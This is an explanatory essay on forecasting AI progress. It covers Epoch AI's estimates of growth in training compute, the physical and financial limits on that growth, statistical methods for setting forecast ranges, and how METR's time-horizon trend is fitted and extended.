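In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with about three times as many models. The table shows how its estimates vary with the rule and the period. All periods end in May 2024.

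| Models counted | Start | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1-fold |
| Among the ten largest at release | 2010 | 5.3-fold |
| Far above the average of their contemporaries (the 2022 rule) | 2010 | 3.7-fold |
| Among the ten largest, without two AlphaGo models | 2018 | 4.2-fold |
| Among the ten largest, with the AlphaGo models | 2018 | 3.3-fold |
| All notable language models | mid-2017 | 9.5-fold |
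| Among the ten largest language models | mid-2020 | 5.0-fold |

Over ten years, the difference between 3.3-fold and 5.3-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of more than 100. Estimated growth stays between 5.1-fold and 5.5-fold a year whether "frontier" means the five largest models, the twenty largest, or any number in between. Defining the frontier by comparison with the average model, instead of by rank, changes the estimate much more.

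The 9.5-fold figure for language models reflects their catching up with the rest of the field. They used little training compute in 2017 and overtook other models around 2020, after which their compute could grow only as fast as the frontier. OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone give 10.9-fold, but the interval is wide, from 4-fold to 63-fold, because there are only five of them.

A single outlier's effect depends on where it falls in the window. If a model lies d orders of magnitude above the line, it changes the fitted slope by

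d × (its year − average year) ÷ sum of (each year − average year)²

Suppose one model appears each year, training compute truly grows fivefold a year, and the 2017 model uses 100 times as much compute as the trend implies. In a window from 2010 to 2020, this outlier falls slightly after the middle and raises the growth estimate to 5.4-fold. In a window from 2017 to 2024, it falls at the start and lowers the estimate to 3.4-fold. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero have the same effect on estimates from Epoch AI's data. Most of their compute went to simulated games, which is a reason to exclude them from a trend for language models. A forecaster ought to decide whether to do so before seeing how it changes the slope.

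Starting the data later avoids mixing old regimes with new ones but makes the estimate less precise. Using only models released after February 2022, Epoch AI estimated 4.4-fold growth a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. It summarized all its fits as 4-fold to 5-fold growth a year.

The latest estimate is similar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives fivefold annual growth since 2020 (90% interval: 4-fold to 6-fold) for language models that were among the five largest at release. This estimate mostly describes the years up to 2025. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If growth has stayed on trend, the largest run of November 2026 used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Outsiders can't easily check this, because developers have stopped disclosing the information needed to estimate compute. In *Frontier AI Forecasting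 Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited 62 systems and found no compute estimate for any of the closed 2026 models.

### What GPT-5 did to the measure

Until 2025, each numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that trend. It probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier in 2025.

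Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in method. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, as on the post-training that follows. From late 2024, new post-training methods for "reasoning" models delivered the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a $20 million pretraining run with $2 million of post-training could replace a $200 million run with the same amount of post-training. OpenAI faced strong competition and had little time to apply the new methods to a larger model.

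Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, developers are increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% to 100% of the pretraining budget in eight months, after which it could keep growing only if total training compute also grew. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* rank first on its capabilities index, but we can no longer tell from a high score whether the training run was large.

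"Frontier training compute" could mean several things, which grow at different rates. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year. Most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which is growth of under 1.6-fold a year. A developer's total research compute includes experiments as well as the final run, and Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller.

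Forecasters also have to decide which compute to count as part of a training run. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, part of the small model's ability arguably comes from the compute used to train the large one.

Forecasters should choose a measure of compute growth that matches their estimate of the compute required. Biological anchors and the Direct Approach both estimate the size of a single training run, so growth in the largest run is the natural measure to use with them. If a forecaster multiplies compute growth from the largest runs by algorithmic gains from the most efficient models, the result doesn't correspond to any model that was actually trained.

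### Where the growth comes from

Training compute equals the money spent on a run times the number of operations each dollar buys. It also equals the number of chips times their effective speed times the length of the run.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that spending on training had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI's latest figure is 3.5-fold, and it finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two Epoch AI figures gives 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured growth in training compute. Bigger budgets therefore account for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

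Epoch AI estimated that, among the physical factors, hardware speed grew by a factor of 1.41 per year, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. Their product is 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2 it estimated directly for training compute, because some models lack data on some of the factors. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth. They also cost more, so spending already includes them, and a forecaster who multiplies growth in spending, price-performance and duration counts duration twice.

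Duration has a natural limit, which follows from the option of starting later. A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start now on today's chips, or wait, buy a better cluster and train for less time. Suppose the cluster it can get grows at a continuous rate g, and it can't upgrade during the run. The compute from a run of length T that ends on the chosen date is then proportional to

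T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. With hardware speed and chip numbers growing as above, a developer's cluster grows 2.4-fold a year and the best run length is 14 months. If algorithms also improve threefold a year and the developer can't change them partway through, the best length falls to 6 months. Epoch AI puts the limit on run length at about 9 months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

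If training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow 2.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold. Epoch AI points out in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* that developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by spreading a run across several of them, as Google and OpenAI have already done. Growth would then depend more on chips and budgets, whose limits are less definite.

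### Setting a prior on a slowdown

The fitted line doesn't show when growth will slow. To set a prior, a forecaster can use the method from Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030, which is to estimate the future supply of each input conservatively and then calculate the largest training run that supply would allow. The lowest of these limits determines how large a run can be.

Data centres take about two years to build, so outsiders can see much of the next two years' capacity under construction. The largest data centre known in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so nine months of training there at a third of top speed would use 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The fivefold trend reaches that level in mid-2027, so existing hardware could support the trend until then if the owner used the whole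 site for one training run.

Meta's planned Hyperion site should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A nine-month training run there would end in late 2028 and use 2.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a third of what the trend requires by then. A run of that size would mean that training compute had grown about 3.5-fold a year since Grok 4. Staying on trend would require several such sites working together, or a larger site that nobody has announced.

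Communication between chips could be another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with the technology of the time, three-month training runs can't efficiently exceed 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because chips would spend more time exchanging data than calculating. The trend passes that limit in late 2027. Faster connections between chips would raise the limit.

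Chip supply sets a looser limit for now. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the share of new chips needed for a training run doubles each year. Starting from 1%, it would reach 100% in less than seven years. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted in *Our latest work* that the leading laboratories still used a minority of the world's AI compute and could increase their share for a few years. After that, Epoch AI expected continued scaling to require an economic transformation.

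*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading systems doubled every 13 months, while their performance doubled every nine. Epoch AI thinks power is a smaller obstacle in the United States than most people believe. It found that the bottlenecks for chips in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, which joins a chip's parts together.

Cost could also limit growth. Training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, the largest training run of 2030 will cost about $260 billion. A company would need very large revenues, or investors who expect them, to pay that for one model.

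Longer construction times could slow growth before funding runs out. Epoch AI's best guess in 2025 was that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between deciding to build and having the chips running. OpenAI's compute was then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would become a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. The slowdown applies to a laboratory's total compute, so training runs could still grow fivefold a year for a while by using a larger share of it.

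These ceilings suggest that growth will start to slow sometime between 2027 and the early 2030s, and forecasters can put a probability distribution over the date. A slowdown has a modest effect on compute at first. If growth drops from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year in mid-2027, the largest run in mid-2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 1.6 × 10³⁰, or one-eighth as much. Each further year at the slower rate doubles the gap, so the prior on a slowdown matters most to forecasters who think AGI needs much more compute than today's runs use.

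### A slowdown built on OpenAI's own plans

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, took a company's plans as the forecast of its compute, and worked out what they would mean for AI's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute. Researchers improve its algorithmic part, A, by running experiments, so the growth of A depends on experimental compute. After a short adjustment period,

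growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. They also assume that training and experiments take constant shares of research compute. If the horizon rises as effective compute to the power γ, then

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

Everything in front of the last term is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a roughly steady rate. The constant is the ratio of the horizon's growth rate to that of compute.

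One forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI then reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the historical trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

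A slowdown in compute growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the growth they require comes after it. If the growth rate halves, a milestone two doublings away at that point comes 14 months late, and one six doublings away comes 42 months late.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 language models. Algorithms are nearly the same within each family, so differences in time horizon should come from compute. On logarithmic scales, the relationship between time horizon and compute was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. But the line levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive.

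The assumption that only compute limits algorithmic progress is more controversial. If researchers' work matters too, slower compute growth will slow algorithmic progress less, as long as the research workforce keeps growing. AI systems could add to that workforce. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, had been doubling roughly every month. Rising usage doesn't prove that agents speed up algorithmic progress, but the model excludes that possibility by assumption.

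The relationship between compute and capability may also be less steady than assumed. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four capability measures, thanks to reasoning models. Its compute data show no matching acceleration. If capability can speed up without faster compute growth, the ratio estimated from 2019 to 2025 isn't fixed, and the estimated delays could be too long.

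Reports from 2026 are more favourable to the spending path. OpenAI's Stargate data centres had only 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026, but Epoch AI expected them to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, and six more American sites were already under construction. Laboratories also have room to take a larger share of the world's chips, which further supports rapid growth until about 2028. A slowdown after that is more plausible because chip output is growing 2.5-fold a year, well below the 2023 pace. User demand could bring the slowdown forward, since researchers can't use the chips that serve customers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for running AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them.

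### Algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute also depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is the least certain growth input. The usual figure for language models is about 3-fold a year. Another estimate is centred on 6-fold, with a range from 1 to 50. Estimates for catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a level some model has already reached, run from 16-fold to 60-fold.

The toy model introduced at the start has a gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, raising compute growth from 4-fold to 6-fold a year shortens the wait from 3.1 years to 2.6. If compute grows 5-fold a year, raising the algorithmic gain from 1-fold (no improvement) to 50-fold a year shortens the wait from 4.7 years to 1.4.

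The range is so wide because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers see capability rise, subtract what they think extra compute contributed, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Compute and algorithms have improved together, so the data don't separate them well. Whitfill and colleagues' model shows how sensitive the subtraction is. A horizon that doubles every seven months gains 0.52 orders of magnitude a year, and fivefold compute growth adds 0.70 a year, which gives

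0.52 = γ × (0.70 + log₁₀ of the yearly algorithmic gain)

The table shows the gain that each value of γ implies.

| γ, the effect of effective compute on time horizon | Implied algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|
| 0.74 | 1.0-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.2-fold |
| 0.4 | 3.9-fold |
| 0.3 | 10-fold |
| 0.2 | 76-fold |

Values of γ from about 0.2 to 0.7 can reproduce the whole range from 1 to 50. Whitfill and colleagues measured the effect of compute within model families, where algorithms barely change, which implies a gain of about 3.5-fold a year. This method separates the effects of compute and algorithms better, but if the levelling off among the largest models is real, γ is lower at the frontier and the implied gain is higher.

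The methods also measure different things. Jaime Sevilla explains in episode 37 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that Epoch AI's estimate for language models tracks the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The result depends on the kind of performance measured, and a measure based on predicting text, for example, can miss much of what post-training adds. It also depends on the period covered. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the switch to reasoning models cut the pretraining needed for some tasks tenfold, which can dominate an estimate covering only a year or two but barely affect one covering ten years.

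Catch-up estimates are high partly because matching a result is easier than achieving it first. A later developer knows that the target is reachable, can copy published methods, and can train a small model on a large one's output without counting the large one's compute. Researchers may also raise the estimates by comparing the first developer with the most efficient of many later ones. Even so, catch-up is fast, and Epoch AI found that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year.

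Nobody has reached AGI, so the frontier rate is the relevant one for estimating how much compute it requires. Multiplying a catch-up rate of 60 by fivefold compute growth would imply that effective compute grows 300-fold a year, but this credits frontier developers with savings that followers make only after someone else has reached the same capability level.

Algorithmic gains may also depend on compute. If experiments drive those gains, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. With compute growing 5-fold a year and algorithms improving 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 17.5-fold. Halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute alone would reduce that to 7.8-fold, while halving both rates would reduce it to 4.2-fold. A simulation that draws the two rates independently will therefore produce too few very slow futures, and probably too few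 very fast ones.

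## How wide should the range around a compute trend be?

Epoch AI's 90% interval around fivefold annual growth in training compute runs from 4-fold to 6-fold. Over five years, those two rates multiply compute by about 1,000 and 7,800, so both ends lie within a factor of about three of the central forecast. The interval only describes uncertainty about the slope of a line fitted to past models, so it is too narrow to use as a 90% range for 2030. It leaves out events that will push future training runs off the line, and the chance that the trend breaks or that a straight line was the wrong model.

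### Slope error and forecast error

An ordinary regression assumes that training compute follows a fixed line with temporary deviations, so unusually large training runs in one year have no effect on the next year's. Under that assumption, a forecaster with enough data could know the slope, and therefore the future trend, almost exactly.

A random walk with drift assumes instead that shocks last. The logarithm of compute rises each year by an average amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock:

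log compute this year = log compute last year + μ + shock

If a bad year leaves compute at a tenth of its expected level, later growth starts from that lower level, and compute returns to the old trend only if it happens to grow faster than expected.

To forecast t years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value and adds t times the estimated drift. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. If the shocks are independent, t of them add up to a variance of tK². The drift is also uncertain. Its estimate is the average of m past yearly changes, which has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the estimate by t multiplies its variance by t². Adding the two parts gives

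variance of the forecast error = K²(t + t²/m)

Suppose K is 0.3 orders of magnitude, an invented figure, and the forecaster has ten years of data. Five years ahead, the variance is 0.09 × (5 + 2.5), or 0.675, and the standard deviation is 0.82. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations above and below the forecast, which is 1.05 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 11, in each direction. The table shows how much of this width comes from each source. Each entry is the factor by which the 80% range extends in each direction.

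| Years ahead | Slope error only | Future shocks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 11 |
| 10 | 16 | 16 | 52 |

Slope error widens the range more than future shocks do only when the horizon is longer than the data record. These figures also hold only if K is known. If the forecaster has to estimate K from the same ten yearly changes, Student's t distribution replaces the normal distribution, and its fatter tails raise the five-year factor from 11 to 14.

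### Borrowing errors from other technologies

The combined records of many technologies can show whether this formula works, though a handful of data points can't. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals, beer and milk. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

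They then ran hindcasts, forecasting from past dates costs that were already known. Each forecast used only the previous six years of data, which give five yearly changes. They repeated this for every possible starting year and horizon, which produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less. Some prices fluctuate far more than others (transistors more than milk, for example), so they divided each error by the noise they had estimated for that technology. This let them pool the errors and compare them with the formula.

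The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond got a good match by letting successive shocks correlate, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to come just before another. If each yearly change also includes θ times the previous year's shock, the variance becomes

K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(t + t²/m) − 2θ] ÷ (1 + θ²)

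With θ at 0.63, the formula reproduced the errors over horizons of up to 20 years. In the invented example, this value widens the five-year range from a factor of 11 to a factor of 23, and the ten-year range from a factor of 52 to a factor of 190. But the average θ estimated from the individual cost records is only about 0.25. The higher value may partly make up for other faults in the model, but it is still the better choice for realistic ranges.

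Some of the trends in these data changed course. Farmer and Lafond didn't model these breaks, but their pooled forecast errors include the effects. The standard error of one trend's slope can't include the effect of a break that hasn't happened yet. They also found that forecasts kept improving as they used more history, up to the 16 years they tested in detail. If trends often changed course, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

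The pooled errors are probably still too small for a forecaster who doesn't know whether a trend will last. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether its costs had really fallen, which nobody forecasting early in that record could have done. One of the 13 technologies they dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Even among the technologies they kept, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slower than forecast, although few records are long enough to test this.

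Choosing a better curve would not help much. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies. These included a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially over time, and Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past costs well but forecast so poorly that the paper left it out of the final comparison. Among the other five, the choice of formula made about a tenth as much difference to the errors as the choice of technology. In a compute forecast, the estimate of K therefore deserves more attention than the shape of the curve.

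Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the error formula from Moore's law to Wright's law and tested it on 51 technologies. The formula is the same for both laws when production grows steadily. But the tests of Wright's law assumed that the forecaster knew future production. A compute forecast that takes future spending as given has the same limitation, and its range has to be wider if the spending is also a guess.

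### Testing the range on the 3.4-month trend

OpenAI's 2018 trend is a good test because it failed badly. Its 3.4-month doubling time adds 1.06 orders of magnitude a year. Extrapolating from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 gives about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2025, which is about 120 times, or 2.1 orders of magnitude, higher than Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶.

A more precise slope would not have prevented this. The fitted line's doubling time was 3.43 months in the original chart, which AI Impacts reproduced, and was rounded to 3.5 in the text. Over five years, that difference changes the forecast by less than 30%.

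OpenAI's fit ran from 2012 to 2017, so m is about 5. With a five-year horizon, the variance is 10K², and an 80% range covers the miss only if K is at least 0.52 orders of magnitude a year. With correlated shocks, K needs to be at least 0.40, so the invented value of 0.3 is too small in both cases.

A forecaster in 2020 could have taken a value for K from Farmer and Lafond, who found that technologies that improve faster also have noisier progress. They fitted both a straight line and a power law to this relationship. For growth as fast as OpenAI's trend, the straight line gives a K of 0.82 and the power law gives 0.42. Both values are extrapolations, because DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data, got cheaper by a factor of only 2.3 a year. The table shows the factor by which the 80% range would have extended in each direction.

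| Yearly noise K (orders of magnitude) | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (invented) | 16 | 36 |
| 0.42 (power law) | 50 | 150 |
| 0.82 (straight line) | 2,000 | 17,000 |

The power law with correlated shocks would have barely covered the miss. The straight line would have covered it easily, but its range is too wide to be very useful. Even with independent shocks, that range runs from 3 × 10²⁵ to 10³² FLOP, or from 2.5-fold to about 50-fold growth a year.

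Starting the test at GPT-3 also understates the trend's error, because most of it had accumulated by then. A 3.4-month doubling time starting from AlphaGo Zero's roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017 gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 2020, about 1,000 times what GPT-3 used. With independent shocks, even a K of 0.82 gives a three-year range of only a factor of 200. By 2025, the forecast from AlphaGo Zero would have been too high by 5.1 orders of magnitude.

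Updating the trend would have helped more than widening the range. Under a random walk, the drift estimate depends only on the first and last data points, because the values in between cancel out. Compute grew by 5.8 orders of magnitude in the eight years from AlexNet to GPT-3, or 0.72 a year. At that pace, the largest run of 2025 would have used 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only about 2.5 times the actual figure. This was partly luck, since an estimate from two models depends heavily on which two they are. The same calculation in 2017, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, would have given 13-fold growth a year, even faster than OpenAI's trend.

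A forecaster could also have checked how much the trend would cost to sustain. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, and the trend implied a run using 200,000 times as much compute by 2025. Even if performance per dollar had improved at its recent rate of 1.49-fold a year, that run would have cost about $130 billion, compared with around $500 million for Grok 4.

### Does AI compute belong with these technologies?

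Farmer and Lafond's data are mostly unit costs, and the price of compute is comparable. The data include transistors and computer memory, whose prices have yearly noise of 0.10 and 0.17 orders of magnitude.

But a set of unit costs includes nothing like spending, which drives most of the growth in training compute. Unit costs fall as engineers at many companies find improvements, while a few executives and investors decide how much to spend on the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Chips improve far too slowly to explain that growth, so most of it must have come from buying or renting more chips.

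Lafond and colleagues' production figures are a closer match for spending, because production also depends on demand and investment. In their data, output of transistors, memory chips, hard drives and laser diodes grew between 1.8-fold and 2-fold a year, with yearly noise from 0.07 to 0.36 orders of magnitude. These figures cover whole industries, where one company's cutbacks can offset another's expansion. The largest training run is one project at one company, so its size should vary more.

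Training compute can also change without new chips. Final training runs use only a minority of research compute, so a laboratory could make its next run several times larger by running fewer experiments, or smaller by running more.

Spending is easier to predict than invention. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending plans to project a slowdown in compute growth after 2028, which a line fitted to past compute could not show. Forecasters can use other technologies to estimate the typical size of surprises, but they should also use any information they have about budgets.

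### How a short record can borrow from longer ones

AI's own record gives a very poor estimate of K. The published figures for AlexNet, AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 and Grok 4 leave three gaps between models. Each gap contributes the squared difference between its growth and the growth the 13-year average would predict, divided by its length in years. Adding these up and dividing by one less than the number of gaps gives an estimate of K², which puts K at 1.0 orders of magnitude. Without AlphaGo Zero, K falls to 0.14, so a single model changes the estimated noise by a factor of seven.

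A hierarchical model makes the estimate more stable. It treats each technology's K as a draw from a common distribution, which the longer records help to estimate. The estimate for a short record then moves towards the typical value, and it moves further when the record contains less data. Nagy and colleagues used this approach to describe how forecast errors differ among their 62 technologies. Separate adjustments for each technology would have required 124 parameters, but the hierarchical model needed three to describe how the adjustments vary.

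For a single K, a simple version of the calculation is

pooled K² = (ν₀K₀² + νK²) ÷ (ν₀ + ν)

Here K₀ is the typical noise of the other technologies, and ν₀ is the weight it gets, measured in virtual observations. These play the same role as the virtual successes in Davidson's rule. K is the noise estimate from AI's own record, and ν is the number of gaps minus one.

For fivefold growth a year, Farmer and Lafond's two fits give K₀ as 0.31 and 0.54, so 0.4 is a reasonable middle value. If we give it the weight of ten observations, which is a judgment, the pooled K is 0.56 with AlphaGo Zero and 0.38 without it. Including that model now changes K by a factor of about 1.5 instead of seven.

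In other fields, researchers can check whether pooling of this kind helps. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) compared three ways of making predictions for seven tools, some of which had little historical data. The total squared error was 0.234 with a separate model for each tool, 0.187 with one model for all seven, and 0.176 with a hierarchical model. For the seventh tool, the single shared model did slightly better than the hierarchical one.

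Pooling can also make an estimate worse. According to *Clustered Local Projections for Short and Ultra-Short Time Series* (2026), a paper on economic data, the model pulls its estimate for a short series towards the wrong value if that series behaves very differently from the others. This could happen with AI compute, since it has grown faster than anything in the technology data. Many of the technologies in that data are also mid-20th-century industrial chemicals, and Lafond and colleagues warn that their sample is probably biased because it comes from examples that earlier researchers chose to publish.

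One remedy is to borrow only from similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024) for energy technologies with little history. Experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it must be customised, and the forecaster uses the range of learning rates among technologies with similar ratings. Sievert and colleagues found that the method's projected cost ranges for solar and wind power overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. For AI compute, a similar approach would give more weight to fast-growing computer hardware than to chemicals or beer. Nobody has validated such a selection for training compute, so a forecaster should keep ν₀ fairly low.

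### A range for 2030

At fivefold growth a year from Grok 4, the largest training run of 2030 would use 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. With a K of 0.4, independent shocks and the 13 years of data since AlexNet, the 80% range extends by a factor of 22 either way, from 7 × 10²⁸ to 3.5 × 10³¹. The slope interval gave a factor of only three, even though it was supposed to cover 90%.

The lower end is plausible, since it only requires growth to average 2.7-fold a year. The upper end is implausible because a run that stays on trend would already cost about $260 billion in 2030, and one 22 times larger would cost almost $6 trillion at the same price per operation. The formula is symmetrical because it doesn't account for what anyone can afford.

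A forecaster can correct for this by discarding every outcome above some cost, just as the toy model discarded draws in which AGI should already exist. With a limit of $500 billion, the 80% range becomes 4 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The median falls to 4.5 × 10²⁹, as if compute grew 3.9-fold a year instead of fivefold. The limit is a guess, but raising it to $1 trillion only moves the median up to about 6 × 10²⁹.

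## How is a trend in AI capability fitted and extended?

Some forecasters extend a trend in what AI systems can already do instead of estimating how much compute AGI requires. Most of them use METR's time horizon, which rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to almost 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The dates they forecast still depend on which AI models they include in the fit, what curve they extend, and how long a horizon they equate with automation.

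### From task results to a time horizon

METR describes its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30.

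Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks under timed conditions. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. This mean is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the times, so one very slow attempt has less influence than it would on an ordinary average. For tasks with no successful attempt, METR's researchers estimated the length. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

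METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each system's results. If t is the time a person needs, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Fitting the curve gives values for h and β. When the task length t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

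METR estimates a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. A curve through both points has a β of 0.6. It predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks and 33% on 40-hour tasks, although METR has no tasks that long. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but for Opus 4.6 the 80% horizon is about ten times shorter.

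The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, and an AI system may finish the same tasks much faster. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) corrects the common misreading of the horizon as the time an AI system can work alone.

### Fitting the line

As with training compute, the next step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × release date

With dates in years, b is the number of doublings per year and 1/b is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues fitted this to 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240.

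They trust the slope more than any single horizon. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI systems, so a sample that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon and leaves the slope almost unchanged. The slope also affects the forecast more than the level does, much as the growth rate did in the toy model. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and at 218 days per doubling, reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8.

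### The choice of window

The slope depends heavily on where the data start. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The table compares its doubling times with the original one.

| Models fitted | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original paper | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Since 2019, January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
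| Since 2023, January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Over two years, the fastest rate multiplies the horizon by about 300 and the slowest by about 12.

Changing the tasks also shortened the doubling time since 2023, from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions, near the start of that period, by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's, near the end, by 55%. Both changes made the trend line steeper. The trend since 2019 barely changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models.

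The shorter windows are defensible because around 2024 developers began training models by trial and error to carry out long sequences of actions. But the 2024 window is short and contained only seven leading models in the original paper. The new training may also have produced a one-time gain. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when this kind of training takes up a sizable share of compute spending and is harder to expand.

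The next measurements were closer to the faster trends. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, reports that the 2019–2025 trend predicted a best horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon measured at the time, about 5 hours. Opus 4.6 came out some ten weeks later. A 207-day doubling time would have given it about 6 hours and an 89-day doubling time about 9, but METR measured almost 12. One model with a wide margin of error can't show which trend is right, but it makes the oldest trend hard to use alone.

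As with compute trends, resampling the models doesn't show which starting year is right. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, fits one line from 2019 and another from 2023, and notes that its resampled ranges also leave out uncertainty about METR's tasks. A simulation can include uncertainty about the starting year by drawing the doubling time from all three windows, but the forecaster has to choose their weights.

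### How reliable are the points on the line?

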